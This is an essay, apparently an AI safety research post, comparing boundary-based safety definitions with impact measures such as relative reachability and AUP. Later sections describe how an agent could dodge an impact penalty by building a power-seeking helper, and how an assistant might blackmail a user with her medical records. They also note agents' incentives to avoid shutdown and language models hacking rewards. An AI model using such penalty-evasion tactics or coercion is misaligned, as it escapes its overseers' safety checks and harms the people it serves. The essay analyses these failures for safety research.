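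The environment has to meet a matching condition. Critch defines a situation rule, which takes the present E, A and P and gives probabilities for the next E and P. The rule fits well only if exfiltration stays low and the environment doesn't cause changes that make the rule inaccurate. Critch calls such an environment "sufficiently hospitable" and suggests this as a definition of an organism's niche. An organism needs both conditions to survive, since low infiltration alone doesn't guarantee it food or air.

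### When a crossing is a violation

When the two paramecia exchange DNA, they cross both boundaries but violate neither, provided that each cell's decision rule keeps operating and leads the cell to open up. If one cell forced its DNA through the other's closed membrane, the same DNA would end up inside, but this would violate the second cell's boundary because its decision rule would have played no part.

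The number of bits that got in can't distinguish these cases, because it doesn't show how the opening came about. Critch explains the difference in words but gives no formula.

The omission matters for anyone who wants a machine to protect boundaries. In davidad's example, a patient agrees to let a surgeon cut out a tumour, but an overzealous protector would stop the surgeon from cutting. To prevent this, davidad wanted to use what Critch calls boundary protocols, procedures for people to open their boundaries to one another, but did not see how to fill in the mathematical details.

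Consent is also hard to recognize in simple organisms. A commenter on Lakin's *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing "safety"* asks whether a virus violates the boundary of the cell it infects. Viruses generally do not puncture the membrane, because the cell lets them in. If the cell's decision rule is whatever its machinery does, the virus enters according to that rule, just as nutrients do. The commenter finds no way to distinguish the two without referring to the cell's preferences, and Lakin had hoped boundaries would make that unnecessary.

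### From a definition to a safety target

Lakin proposes that preserving an agent's membrane might account for much, though not all, of its safety. A bacterium survives only if its membrane holds, and a mind keeps its integrity only if it can resist manipulation. Low infiltration would show that nothing has pierced the membrane. To respect a bacterium, an AI would only have to leave its membrane intact, without working out what the bacterium wants.

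Infiltration does not account for consent, so a surgeon's knife counts as piercing if an attacker's does. Whether a knife counts at all can depend on the length of a time step. Critch's variables describe the skin completely, including any blade passing through it. If the steps are short enough, the blade affects the organs only through the skin, just as light affects the brain only through the eyes, and the formula gives no leak from the environment (E) to the organs (V). Critch left the choice of step length for future work and did not think it crucial.

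In the comments under Lakin's post, davidad avoided this problem by defining boundaries as divisions of an abstract model of the world rather than of physical space. The model includes the usual ways information reaches a person through the senses. An action pierces the boundary if it causes this model to predict worse than a second model that has the same parts but allows any influence between them. Ordinary speech doesn't pierce the boundary, because the first model already includes hearing, but a sound loud enough to cause damage does, because it changes the person in ways the model doesn't represent as perception.

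davidad's larger hope was to state safety as a list of measurable features. *«Boundaries» for formalizing a bare-bones morality* (Lakin, 2023) collects the relevant statements. The central one is the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. It concerns trajectories, meaning possible courses of events in a model of the world. Each feature gives a trajectory a score of zero or below. The hypothesis is that people could understand these features, that scores near zero on all of them would make existential safety very likely, and that existing science could achieve such scores. Boundary violations were davidad's main candidate for the features.

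davidad wanted an AI that would do more than keep its own boundary violations near zero. His "night watchman" would be a very powerful AI that protects its citizens' boundaries from one another and from other AIs, with a credible threat of force. It would score the world by the worst case among all its citizens, counting both boundary violations and shortfalls in basic natural resources. Benefits to many people therefore could not make up for a serious violation of one. But once one person had suffered a serious violation, smaller violations of everyone else would not change the score. The unreachability measure has the same fault, because once the agent has broken one vase, breaking more does not increase the penalty.

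According to davidad, the night watchman could protect people from violence and pandemics but probably not from cancer, because cancer develops inside a person's boundary. Lakin supports the general aim but disagrees with giving an AI the task of minimizing boundary violations.

davidad, whose full name is David Dalrymple, later had the chance to pursue these ideas as the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). ARIA's *Funded projects* gives its budget as £59 million. The programme set out to give AI systems mathematical safety guarantees, which require someone to write down exactly what "safe" means. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, offers an example: an upper limit on the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This compares the outcome with inaction, as many impact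 measures do, and involves no Markov blanket.

The programme has since moved further from the original plan. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), general-purpose models improved so quickly that davidad saw much less value in paying a team to develop specialized ones. davidad has handed the programme over to Nora Ammann, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists davidad as a technical advisor. Ammann's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moves £18 million from machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof, which will first be applied to cybersecurity. It keeps the comparison with doing nothing as its example of a specification and does not propose agents' boundaries as a target. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

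### An override that never varies

Infiltration measures how much the environment's state reveals about what a person does next. A part of the environment that never varies therefore adds nothing to measured infiltration, however much force it applies to the person.

Suppose that a machine decides at random, at each step, whether to lift a person's arm, and that the person would otherwise keep it down. Infiltration then depends on how often the machine intervenes:

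| Share of steps on which the machine lifts the arm | Infiltration per step |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 bits |
| 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 100% | 0 bits |

The score rises with interference up to the halfway point and then falls, so that a machine that controls the arm at every step has the same score as one that never touches it. Under total control, the rule "the arm goes up" describes the person perfectly, so the formula counts it as the person's own decision rule.

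Including some histories without the machine helps only a little. Suppose that half the possible histories contain a machine that always lifts the arm, and the other half contain no machine. On the first step, infiltration is 1 bit. After that, the raised arm, which is part of A, already shows that the machine is there, so knowing E adds nothing. Over 1,000 steps, the average is 0.001 bits. The maximum is still 1 bit, so whether the takeover shows up depends on the choice of Agg.

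Another remedy is to fix the decision rule in advance, based on how the person normally behaves. If the normal rule gives a 1% chance that the arm goes up on any step, the description error under constant control is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per step, all of it misfit rather than infiltration.

davidad's version works in a similar way, because it uses a model of how people typically behave. Asked about someone who encloses an occupied house in concrete, davidad answered that this would probably pierce the boundary, since the model assumes that people can walk out into the street. But if the person inside is already a prisoner, more concrete adds no further prediction error. The result therefore depends on what the model counts as normal, much as an impact measure depends on its baseline.

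One critic on LessWrong concluded that the definition should rest on interventions, meaning deliberate changes to one part of a system to see what else changes. To test for an override, you would switch the machine off, at least in a causal model, and check whether the arm stays down. The critic's example is Lenia, a smooth-moving relative of the Game of Life where stable patterns called gliders travel across the screen. If a glider moves through an empty world, many arbitrary ways of dividing that world would probably show little leakage, because little happens there. The glider's boundary becomes meaningful only in a world with hazards such as bullets, where the glider holds together and other patterns might not. Critch's formulas need a probability for every possible history, so somebody has to decide which hazards to include. The critic would start instead from the mechanisms that produce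 the hazards. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but it requires a causal model of the world before anyone can measure a boundary.

### Boundaries that move

Abram Demski raised a different objection in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* (2023), crediting the argument to Sam Eisenstat. In a physical model of the world whose variables describe small regions of space at particular times, a Markov blanket is a fixed set of those variables. But a cat may run left or right depending on where it hears a noise. A blanket drawn around both routes contains a lot of empty air, while one drawn around only the regions certain to contain the cat no longer encloses it once it runs.

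Finding out which way the cat went doesn't help, because a Markov blanket depends on the probabilities in the model before anyone learns the actual values. Once you know every value, no variable gives new information about another, so any set of variables would qualify as a blanket. You could build a model with a variable that stands for the cat wherever it goes, but you would have to locate the cat first, so you would no longer need a blanket to find it.

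John Wentworth replied that this notion of a blanket is too narrow, because a blanket can be any quantity that makes inside and outside independent, such as "the temperature of the cat's skin, wherever the skin is". It does not have to be a set of points in a causal diagram. Demski agreed and pointed out that you can know such quantities form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Demski first marked the whole post as no longer endorsed, and later added "unless they're non-causal" to its title.

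The new title keeps part of the objection. Quantities that follow a moving animal may not correspond to anything in a causal diagram of the physical world, and Critch needs causal direction to tell perceptions from actions. Another commenter pointed out that Critch's definition already lets V, A and P be arbitrary functions of the world's state, so they can follow the cat. The infiltration formula needs only such quantities and their probabilities, so it still gives a number, but it is harder to show that the number measures influence from outside to inside rather than correlation.

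### Finding boundaries in data

Neither Critch's definition nor the targets that Lakin and davidad built on it came with an experiment in which an AI agent learned to keep infiltration low. The nearest thing to an implementation is a program in Gunnar Zarncke's *Unsupervised agent discovery* (2025), which looks for boundaries but does not protect them. Zarncke simulated several simple agents in a shared environment and recorded all their variables without labels. The program groups variables that share a lot of information, then tests whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket, allowing a small amount of leakage. If the test fails, the program repeats the process with fewer groups. It then sorts the variables in each group into inputs, outputs and internal states.

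The program found agents in this simulated data, but it merged any that interacted or shared resources, because they were no longer independent enough to pass the test. It also treated several solar panels as one agent because they all responded to sunlight in the same way. Variables that rarely changed ended up in the wrong category because, like the constant override, they provided little information, so Zarncke altered the simulated agents to avoid rare changes. Zarncke left interventions out of the project but notes that they would help, since people also test whether something is an agent by prodding it to see if it evades them.

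Merging agents that interact would be a serious fault in a safety system, because the people an AI should protect constantly interact with one another and with the AI. If the program groups a person and an AI together, the AI's influence on the person no longer crosses any boundary.

Zarncke states that the method cannot yet find agents in real-world data. The computation needed grows combinatorially with the number of variables, and the method requires observing what happens inside each agent. This is possible in a simulation, and perhaps for an AI whose developers can inspect it, but not for people, whose internal states are the viscera, V, in Critch's formula.

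## Is boundary respect a special case of low impact?

If respecting boundaries were one way of having a low impact, every boundary violation would count as a large impact. We can test this in a very small world that contains a vase nobody owns, which is whole or broken, and a choice of Ana's, 0 or 1, such as whether she keeps her arm down or raises it. This world has four possible states. A robot can break the vase but can't mend it. It can also override Ana's choice by moving her arm, and it can move the arm back later. The scores below come from applying the published formulas to this world, and the argument they support is not a published theorem.

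| What the robot does | States it can still reach | Relative reachability, undiscounted | Infiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the vase | 2 of 4 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Sets Ana's choice by flipping a fair coin | 4 of 4 | 0 | 1 bit |

Once the vase is broken, the robot can never again reach either of the two states with a whole vase, so relative reachability counts a loss of two states out of four. Infiltration is zero because the vase can affect Ana only through her senses, as when she jumps at the sound of it smashing.

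When the robot sets Ana's arm by a coin flip, it can still reach all four states because it can put the arm back. Relative reachability is therefore 0, but infiltration is 1 bit, as it was for the machine that lifted a person's arm on a coin toss.

The two measures rank the acts in opposite orders, so no change of units can turn one into the other. Discounting doesn't change the ranking. If each change takes one step and γ is 0.99, breaking the vase scores 0.4975 and the override at most 0.005. The state weights that Krakovna and colleagues suggest don't help in the undiscounted case either, because the override doesn't make any state less reachable, so every weight is multiplied by zero. If the robot flipped its coin at every step for the rest of Ana's life, relative reachability would stay at 0 while infiltration averaged 1 bit per step.

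The measures agree about some acts. If the robot killed Ana on the toss of a coin, it could no longer reach any state in which she is alive, and it would also bypass her senses and choices. Many of the worst boundary violations are irreversible, which may be why the two ideas are easy to confuse.

### Why the scores differ

Relative reachability counts the robot's options, so Ana's choice matters only as something the robot can set. Both scores would stay the same if we replaced Ana with a lamp that the robot could switch on and off. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) makes the general point that reachability analysis and AUP measure what an action rules out from the agent's perspective, not what humans can do. Relative reachability can even penalize protecting Ana. Suppose she never raises her arm of her own accord, and the robot gives her a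 device that prevents the robot from moving her. The robot can no longer reach the states with her arm up, so the measure penalizes it for giving her the device.

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, describe a close parallel in which a manager's scheduling assistant keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms, making it harder for everyone else to arrange their own work. They argue that an assistant can weaken the influence of a bystander's actions without making any state unreachable, so measures based on reachability would show no change. They instead measure how much information the bystander's actions carry about later states. If Ana tries to raise her arm on half of all steps, the coin-flipping robot reduces that information from 1 bit to 0. A robot that always lifts her arm does the same, but measuring infiltration would not detect it.

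Counting Ana's options instead of the robot's would still not be enough. If the robot overrides her once and then stops, she can lower her arm one step later and still achieve almost everything she could before, because the violation lies in how her arm went up. Relative reachability uses only what the robot can reach from two states, the actual one and the baseline, while infiltration depends on the process, because it is calculated from the probabilities that one state leads to another.

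Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, uses the example of an electrician to explain why process matters. A job has a goal, such as a working thermostat, and a scope, which covers what the worker may use and consider in reaching that goal. An electrician who hacked your thermostat to email your mother from your account would directly touch only electrical things, and the email might be harmless, but sending it would still be outside the scope. Critch calls the scope a constraint on the process as well as on the outcome.

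Turner had already objected to treating impact as a difference between states of the world. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (2019) lists events such as losing your keys, being locked in a room and losing your sight, which matter a lot to the person but may change few objects. Turner argues that an event has impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want. This definition brings impact closer to boundaries, but AUP still calculates that ability from the state an action leads to, so two identical states have the same value however they came about.

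The measures also differ in what they compare. Infiltration compares two predictions of what Ana will do, one that uses the state of the outside world and one that doesn't. It has no baseline, so it doesn't depend on who is responsible. If a neighbour flips the coin and moves Ana's arm while the robot stands idle, infiltration is still 1 bit, because the neighbour and the robot are both part of her environment. A robot told to keep her infiltration low would have a reason to restrain the neighbour, just as the starting-state baseline gives a robot a reason to take the sushi off the belt. With an inaction baseline, the idle robot's impact would be zero.

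A designer who wants a rule about the robot's own conduct could subtract the infiltration that would have occurred if the robot had done nothing. But this requires the kind of baseline that impact measures use, and it raises the same difficulty of defining what counts as doing nothing.

Finally, the two measures need different information in advance. Relative reachability needs a set of states, a model of what the robot can do and a no-op, but it can be calculated without identifying Ana as a person. Infiltration can't be calculated until someone has specified which parts of the world are her viscera, perceptions and actions, and has done the same for every other person the robot should respect. This extra work lets the measure distinguish Ana from a lamp, but it also creates a new way to fail. If the designer wrongly assigns Ana's arm to the environment, moving it doesn't count as a direct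 influence on her.

### Can an impact measure include boundaries?

The example might only show that relative reachability values the wrong things. Krakovna and colleagues' general formula adds up losses over any sources of value, so a designer could include the integrity of each person:

penalty = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(integrityᵢ(b) − integrityᵢ(s), 0)

Here integrityᵢ(s) is a number for how intact person i is in state s, b is the baseline and wᵢ is a weight.

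The nearest existing method uses other people's welfare instead of their integrity. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024), in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, give an AI extra reward at the end of its task according to how well other agents can expect to do afterwards. The AI doesn't know what the others want, so it works with a set of possible value functions V and a probability P(V) for each. One version of the extra reward is

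Σ P(V) · min(V(s), V(s₀))

where s₀ is the starting state and s the final one. The AI loses reward for leaving others worse off but gains nothing for leaving them better off. Since min(V(s), V(s₀)) equals V(s₀) − max(V(s₀) − V(s), 0), and the AI can't change V(s₀), this reward creates the same incentive as a penalty on decreases from the starting state. It therefore belongs to the same family as relative reachability, with other agents' values in place of the robot's options.

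Alamdari and colleagues illustrate a related version that adds up people's values, each weighted by a "caring coefficient". In their example, an AI, Alice and Bob all want to reach an exit. Each step loses them 1 point, and Alice loses 20 points if someone walks on her flowers. An AI that ignores Alice cuts through her garden. With a coefficient of 1 for Alice, it walks around. With a coefficient of 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces Bob to take the longer path too. The fence is worth building because trampled flowers would now lose the AI 200 points. This AI protects the garden because of how Alice feels about it, and it accepts a longer walk for Bob as part of the tradeoff. A boundary rule would instead depend on whether anyone had entered without her permission.

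Including integrity in the formula works when a violation leaves lasting damage. If the robot injures Ana's arm or impairs her memory, her integrity is lower in the resulting state than in the baseline, and the designer can make the penalty as large as they like.

It fails when the state doesn't record the damage. Suppose that in one history the robot announces the result of its coin flip, and Ana, who has agreed to follow it, raises her arm. In another, the robot lifts her arm without asking. Both histories end with her arm up and the vase whole. Had the robot done nothing, both would have ended with her arm down and the vase whole. If the state records only the arm and the vase, s is the same in both histories, and so is b. The penalty is therefore the same, whatever the weights and however the designer defines integrity. But infiltration is 0 bits in the first history and 1 bit in the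 second.

The case is even simpler when the coin lands on the choice Ana was about to make anyway, which happens half the time. After the robot moves her arm, the state is exactly the baseline state, so every value difference is zero.

Infiltration doesn't always reflect consent either. If Ana asks the robot to lift her arm at random as part of her physiotherapy, infiltration is again 1 bit, the same problem as in davidad's surgeon example.

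Some philosophers of autonomy also think history matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, John Christman holds that people act autonomously on a desire only if they would not reject it after reflecting on how they came to have it. In his early work, Gerald Dworkin likewise held that people who identify with their motives are not autonomous if other people's influence produced that identification in the wrong way. On such views, two people could have the same desires now but only one be autonomous. Someone who judged autonomy only by how well a person's present attitudes fit together would have less reason to object to a comparison of states.

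### What if the state records the history?

A complete description of the world would usually differ between the two histories, because Ana would remember whether she had agreed. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* includes every detail of her brain in the state. The argument from identical states therefore applies to the simplified states that a robot would use for planning, and to overrides that leave no trace.

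A designer can also add the missing history to the state, as a permanent record of whether anyone has ever overridden Ana without her consent. There are now eight states. Suppose also that Ana sometimes changes her mind, so either choice can occur without the robot forcing it. Before the robot acts, all eight states are reachable. One override removes the four with a clean record, and breaking the vase removes the four with a whole vase. Undiscounted relative reachability is 0.5 for each action.

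The tie holds only for the first override. The record already shows an override after that, so a second adds no penalty. Replacing the record with a counter of overrides would fix this. If the counter runs from 0 to 99, there are 400 states, and each override removes four of them, for a penalty of 0.01. The penalty for breaking the vase is still 0.5, so fifty overrides of Ana count the same as one broken vase.

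The designer can change this exchange rate with weights, but the impact measure doesn't determine what it should be. The measure also treats states in which someone has overridden Ana as worth keeping within reach, unless the designer gives them no weight. Someone still has to write the rule for when the counter goes up. That rule is a definition of a boundary violation, so the formula can include boundary respect only after someone has defined it by other means.

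Another possible solution is to score actions instead of states. AUP already assigns values to actions, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lets a designer replace those values with arbitrary scores. Such a score could penalize the robot for moving Ana's arm but not for announcing the coin flip. However, the designer still has to know which actions override people. A score that covered only arm-lifting would add one more entry to a list of forbidden effects.

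Critch considered a similar translation. A designer could use Lagrangian duality, a standard technique that can turn a constraint into a penalty with a suitable weight, to combine a job's scope and goal into one objective. Critch calls this a mistake, but the argument in Part 3b rests mainly on the example of the electrician. The formulas don't determine whether to use a constraint or a penalty. A designer could make relative reachability a constraint or infiltration a penalty, and an agent penalized for both infiltration and lost reachability would have a reason to leave both Ana and the vase alone.

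### Can boundaries replace impact measures?

Critch favours the opposite reduction. The August 2022 plan from Critch's start-up, Encultured AI, recast both "minimizing side effects" and attempts to avoid "over-optimizing" as respect for boundaries. It described boundaries as more specific than constraints, because they mark out where in the world a living system functions.

That December, Critch developed the idea by treating mild optimization and impact regularization together. A mild optimizer doesn't optimize more than it has to, so it needs a criterion for "enough". Impact regularization provides a criterion for "too much". Critch suggests that "enough" will usually mean enough to keep some living or life-supporting system functioning, such as enough food for a person, enough money for a business, or enough highway repairs to avoid damaging cars and the people in them. "Too much" will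 often mean violating the boundary of such a system.

This gives the agent a stopping point, which relative reachability and AUP don't provide. But a robot that makes paperclips from metal nobody owns could go far past "enough" without crossing anyone's boundary. Doing enough can also conflict with respecting boundaries, as when the only way to make a highway safe is to build on somebody's land. Critch's claim is about what is usually or often true, so a single counterexample like the ownerless vase doesn't refute it. Its value depends on how well it fits ordinary examples, and Critch offers three kinds.

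Moving money from one company to another without permission from the relevant stakeholders is one case that boundaries handle well. A company's accounts may look the same after a theft as after a payment it approved, and a robot that can return the money has lost no options, so a comparison of states can miss the theft. Critch's distinction between active and passive features helps describe what went wrong. Deposits can count as passive, since customers make them, while withdrawals count as active and should depend only on the company's decisions. A theft is then a direct influence from the environment on the company's actions.

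The measure still doesn't reflect how much is stolen. If a thief flips a coin to decide whether to take a sum of money, infiltration is 1 bit for both £1 and £1 million. Somebody also has to decide who owns what. A commenter on *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* points out that property or a town's authority may have several possible boundaries, and that culture, law and custom determine which one people use.

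Critch's next example is encroaching on a person's autonomy, privacy or freedom. Ana's arm is a case of autonomy. Exfiltration captures the loss of privacy. If the robot scans Ana's brain and learns which of two equally likely choices she is about to make, exfiltration is 1 bit, while relative reachability and infiltration are both zero. The boundary measures fit freedom less well. If the robot locks Ana's door and she sees this and stays in her chair, the lock has affected her only through her eyes, and she still decides what to do with her body, so infiltration and exfiltration need not rise. She has lost access to places she could have gone, and a measure of her options would capture that more directly.

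The last example is destroying a beautiful park to build a road or a detour. Critch says a directed Markov blanket can describe the park's boundary too, but does not show how. The trees and birds might each count as living systems under Part 3a, but the park as a whole doesn't obviously make the decisions that the definition requires. Part 3b avoids this problem by including "life-supporting" systems as well as living ones, a wider category that Part 3a doesn't define.

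Alternatively, we could treat the park as part of the territory of the city that runs it. The city does make decisions, so a robot would know whom to ask. If the city agrees to the road, building it violates no boundary. This is an advantage over impact measures such as relative reachability, which would penalize the loss of the park no matter who had approved it. But the boundary then protects the city's authority over the park, so the trees are safe only as long as the city wants them.

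The other possibility is to draw the boundary around the park itself because people value it. Critch has warned that a boundary is more than an arbitrary constraint or social norm, and Chipmonk (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes*, describes the opposite view as a common misunderstanding. Drawing a boundary around whatever people find beautiful comes close to that misunderstanding. Critch also wants boundaries to be more fundamental than preferences, but here a preference decides where the boundary goes.

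Such a line would not measure the loss well either. If a developer flips a coin to decide whether to bulldoze the park, 1 bit enters the park from outside, just as it does if a gardener flips a coin to choose between tulips and daffodils. And if a park can have a boundary without making decisions, so can the ownerless vase. Flipping a coin to decide whether to break the vase would then count as 1 bit of infiltration, but so would flipping one to decide whether to turn it to face the window. Relative reachability distinguishes breaking the vase from turning it, because the robot can turn the vase back.

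## Which harms does a low-impact objective permit?

Relative reachability and AUP penalize an action for how much it changes what the agent can do, compared with a baseline. They permit harms that don't change what the agent can do, as well as harms whose penalty is smaller than the task reward they bring.

### Harm that inaction would also have caused

In the winding-road example described by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent receives no penalty for spilling coffee that a crash would have spilled anyway. It also receives no penalty for harming the passengers or anything else the crash would have harmed.

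AUP in its usual form can even favor the spill. Suppose one step without steering causes the crash. An auxiliary goal is worth 10 if the car stays on the road with the coffee in its cup, 6 if it stays on the road but the coffee spills, and 0 after a crash. AUP penalizes any difference from the no-op, so careful steering has a penalty of 10 and steering with a spill has a penalty of only 6. If AUP counted only decreases, both penalties would be 0.

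*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that starting the comparison earlier doesn't always help. If the agent takes over from a human driver, the car is already moving in the starting state, so an agent that had done nothing since then would also have crashed. A designer could replace the no-op with a policy that experts know to be safe, but writing one takes time and isn't always feasible. The paper concludes that researchers have to solve this problem before impact measures can be useful for tasks that need continuous control.

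Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, describe a far more serious case. Suppose that if the agent does nothing, somebody else will build a hostile AI that destroys nearly everything. The future-task bonus depends on what an agent could still reach in the baseline world. Almost nothing is reachable there after the destruction, so the bonus falls to zero whatever the real agent does, and only the task reward guides it. An agent that had prevented the disaster would then receive no penalty for causing one of its own. Relative reachability with the inaction baseline has the same problem, because R(b; x) is zero for nearly every state x, and the agent isn't penalized for making those states unreachable. Schimpf and Fluri offer their argument as a hypothesis and ran no experiments.

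A boundary rule would count some of these harms. Infiltration is not measured against a baseline, so seizing a passenger's arm at random would increase infiltration even if the alternative were a crash. The rule would count stained seats only if it protected the owner's property as well as the owner's body.

### Harm that leaves the agent's options unchanged

The robot that set Ana's arm by a coin flip paid no relative reachability penalty, because it could always put the arm back. Copying private data can also go unpenalized. An assistant that copies Ana's medical records while booking her travel can delete the copy later, so it can still reach every state it could reach before. If it published the records, it couldn't make readers forget them, and a sufficiently detailed measure would penalize that loss of reachable states.

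Suppose the assistant threatens to publish the records unless Ana approves a purchase. She approves it, and the assistant could cancel the order the next day, so the relative reachability penalty is again zero.

AUP can catch some of this because it also penalizes increases in an agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals. If the records gave the assistant lasting power over Ana, they would make it better able to pursue many goals, so AUP would penalize it for obtaining them. But if the assistant had the records from the start because its job required them, using them to frighten her might barely change what it can do. Turner has acknowledged that AUP can also miss distant harms. If an agent's actions break a vase on the other side of the planet, the loss may never affect the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goals.

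The designer could add auxiliary values that reflect what people care about, such as privacy. Lindner and colleagues note that these values would have to be roughly right in every state the agent might reach. Writing them gives the designer another chance to misspecify a reward, the problem that led researchers to impact measures.

Critch's formulas miss some of this harm. The threat reaches Ana through her eyes or ears and she then decides what to do, so infiltration can stay at zero. Copying her records causes no exfiltration from her, because they are on a hospital's server rather than in her body. To count the copying, the rule would have to treat the hospital as a system with its own boundary.

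### Harm that the measure cannot tell from harmless change

Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant. It is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases, compared with an idle plant. Some possible reactions release toxic waste and others harmless gases such as oxygen, but the penalty depends only on mass.

Suppose one reaction makes 10 tonnes of product and 2 tonnes of toxic waste, while another makes 10 tonnes of product and 3 tonnes of oxygen. With a penalty of λ per tonne of waste, the scores are

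Toxic reaction: 10 − 2λ

Oxygen reaction: 10 − 3λ

The AI does best by choosing the toxic reaction when λ is between 0 and 5 and by shutting the plant down when λ is above 5, so no positive λ makes it choose oxygen.

Relative reachability or AUP might do better, but only if the poison damaged something the AI's own options depended on. Otherwise the measure needs information about which changes are bad. Krakovna has suggested that an agent could learn much of this without explicit instruction, by observing how people have arranged the world. Measuring infiltration would not reliably distinguish the two gases either, because people breathe in both, and davidad expected clean air to need its own specification.

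### Harm that a large enough reward pays for

Enough reward can outweigh any penalty, so the agent's choice depends heavily on the penalty weight λ. Suppose a useful plan earns 1 point and has an impact of 1, while a harmful plan earns 9.5 points and has an impact of 10. Doing nothing scores 0, the useful plan scores 1 − λ, and the harmful plan scores 9.5 − 10λ. The agent therefore picks the useful plan only if λ is between about 0.944 and 1. It picks the harmful plan if λ is lower and does nothing if λ is higher.

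A cautious designer might start with a high λ and lower it by 0.2 at a time until the agent acts. The agent does nothing at λ = 1.1 and carries out the harmful plan at 0.9. Lindner and colleagues warn of this kind of jump and credit Armstrong and Levinstein with observing that the range of useful values can be very small.

Turner answers that the range will be wide if the measure penalizes catastrophes much more than useful plans. If the harmful plan had an impact of 100 instead of 10, any λ between about 0.086 and 1 would work. Schimpf and Fluri call Turner's guarantees about choosing λ promising. But the guarantees depend on the measure assigning a large impact to every catastrophic plan, including plans nobody has thought of.

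The penalty may also be missing when the agent first needs it, because agents learn reachability and auxiliary values from experience. In the 2020 SafeLife experiments, the agent had no auxiliary goal until it had explored at random. Schimpf and Fluri object that an agent can do harm while it learns these values in the real world, and that values learned in simulation may not carry over to the real world.

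Armstrong and Levinstein proposed capping the task reward to deal with high rewards. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* combines a cap with a strict order of priority. The agent has five separate scores, listed here from highest to lowest priority: deference, preserving access to the off switch, truthfulness, low impact and a bounded task reward. The low-impact score extends AUP to agents that have only beliefs about the state of the world. The weights on the five scores are far enough apart that no gain in a lower-priority score can make up for a loss in a higher-priority one.

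An agent that gave low impact strict priority over its task would do nothing whenever the task had even a slight impact, because the no-op has an AUP penalty of zero. A designer could avoid this by treating all impacts below some threshold as equal, but would then have to choose the threshold.

Experiments with language models also suggest that raising a penalty has limited effect. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) multiplied the points that models lost for bad outcomes, such as an account suspension, by factors from 0 to 20. Heavier penalties narrowed or slowed the models' exploration but did not fundamentally change the objective they were optimizing. Those penalties applied to listed outcomes, so the result concerns penalties in general rather than impact measures.

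A boundary rule has the same weakness if the designer makes it a penalty, and avoids it if the designer makes it a constraint.

### Delayed harm

Under the stepwise baseline, the agent that left the front door open had no reason to go back and shut it. Krakovna has described the same problem with a car. The agent must accelerate to reach its destination, and the car then keeps rolling at a constant speed unless the agent brakes. There is a red light ahead, and a pedestrian is crossing.

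The stepwise baseline fails here as it did with the door. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, and from then on the collision is the default outcome. Driving on therefore adds no penalty, but braking probably does. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to stop.

But the inaction baseline also gives the agent a reason to put the rescued vase back on the belt. Braking and returning the vase both offset an earlier action, and neither baseline encourages the first while discouraging the second. One proposed way out is to reward the agent only while its task stays done. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections:

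- A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore harm that comes with the finished state.
- Many tasks have no finished state, because the agent earns reward bit by bit.
- An agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off.

Lindner and colleagues propose instead using a causal graph to decide which effects the agent may undo. The agent would have to leave alone whatever follows from reaching its goal, but could undo its other effects. The vase survives because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent must not put it back. The open door is not a consequence of arriving at the shop, so the agent may shut it. The method requires a causal graph of the environment, and they leave open how to extend it to tasks without a single goal state.

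The rollouts can mislead because they simulate the agent doing nothing after its current action. In the simulation, an agent that jumps can't prepare for its landing, so the measure may penalize a safe jump. Lindner and colleagues suggest predicting what the agent would actually do next. Schimpf and Fluri add that prediction errors build up over a long rollout. This problem is worst for methods that simulate inaction from the start, so the baseline that handles the red light correctly is also especially hard to compute.

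The collision would count under a boundary rule when it happened, however long ago the car had accelerated, because the rule doesn't use a baseline that could already include the collision. The agent would still have to foresee the collision in time to brake.

### Harm done through a helper

AUP penalizes changes in what one agent can do. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the agent could avoid the penalty by building a second agent. The second agent would pursue the same task, but any penalty in its objective would still depend on the original agent's abilities, so it could gain any amount of power without penalty as long as those abilities stayed the same.

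Suppose an auxiliary goal is worth 10 to the original agent. A powerful helper might raise that to 50, and AUP would penalize the increase. So the original agent programs the helper to hinder it if it ever pursues that goal, just enough to keep the goal's value at 10. Qᵢ is calculated with this hindrance included, so it stays at 10. The original agent never pursues the goal, so the helper never has to hinder it. Once the helper is running, the original agent can stay inactive forever, with a penalty of zero, while the helper completes the task with no real limit on its power. If the measure penalized only increases in ability, the helper could dismantle the original agent instead.

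Turner tried to fix this by making the agent's own task the only auxiliary goal, so that building a helper that makes the task easier increases the penalty. But the penalty then no longer discourages ordinary side effects, such as breaking the vase, because it applies only when the agent gets better at its own task.

Armstrong described a way around this version too, though Turner credits someone named Ofer with noticing it first. The penalty compares each building step with pausing for one step. Suppose the agent designs the helper to waste one step if it is finished on schedule, but to start work immediately if it is finished one step late. Building and pausing then lead to the same expected reward, so the agent can build the helper without a penalty. Turner basically agreed with Armstrong that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can change what the formula counts as its abilities.

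Infiltration doesn't depend on who causes it, so an AI that aims to keep infiltration of people low would have a reason not to build a helper that overrides them. A rule about the AI's own conduct wouldn't cover the helper's actions unless building the helper counted as part of that conduct.

### Blocking useful change

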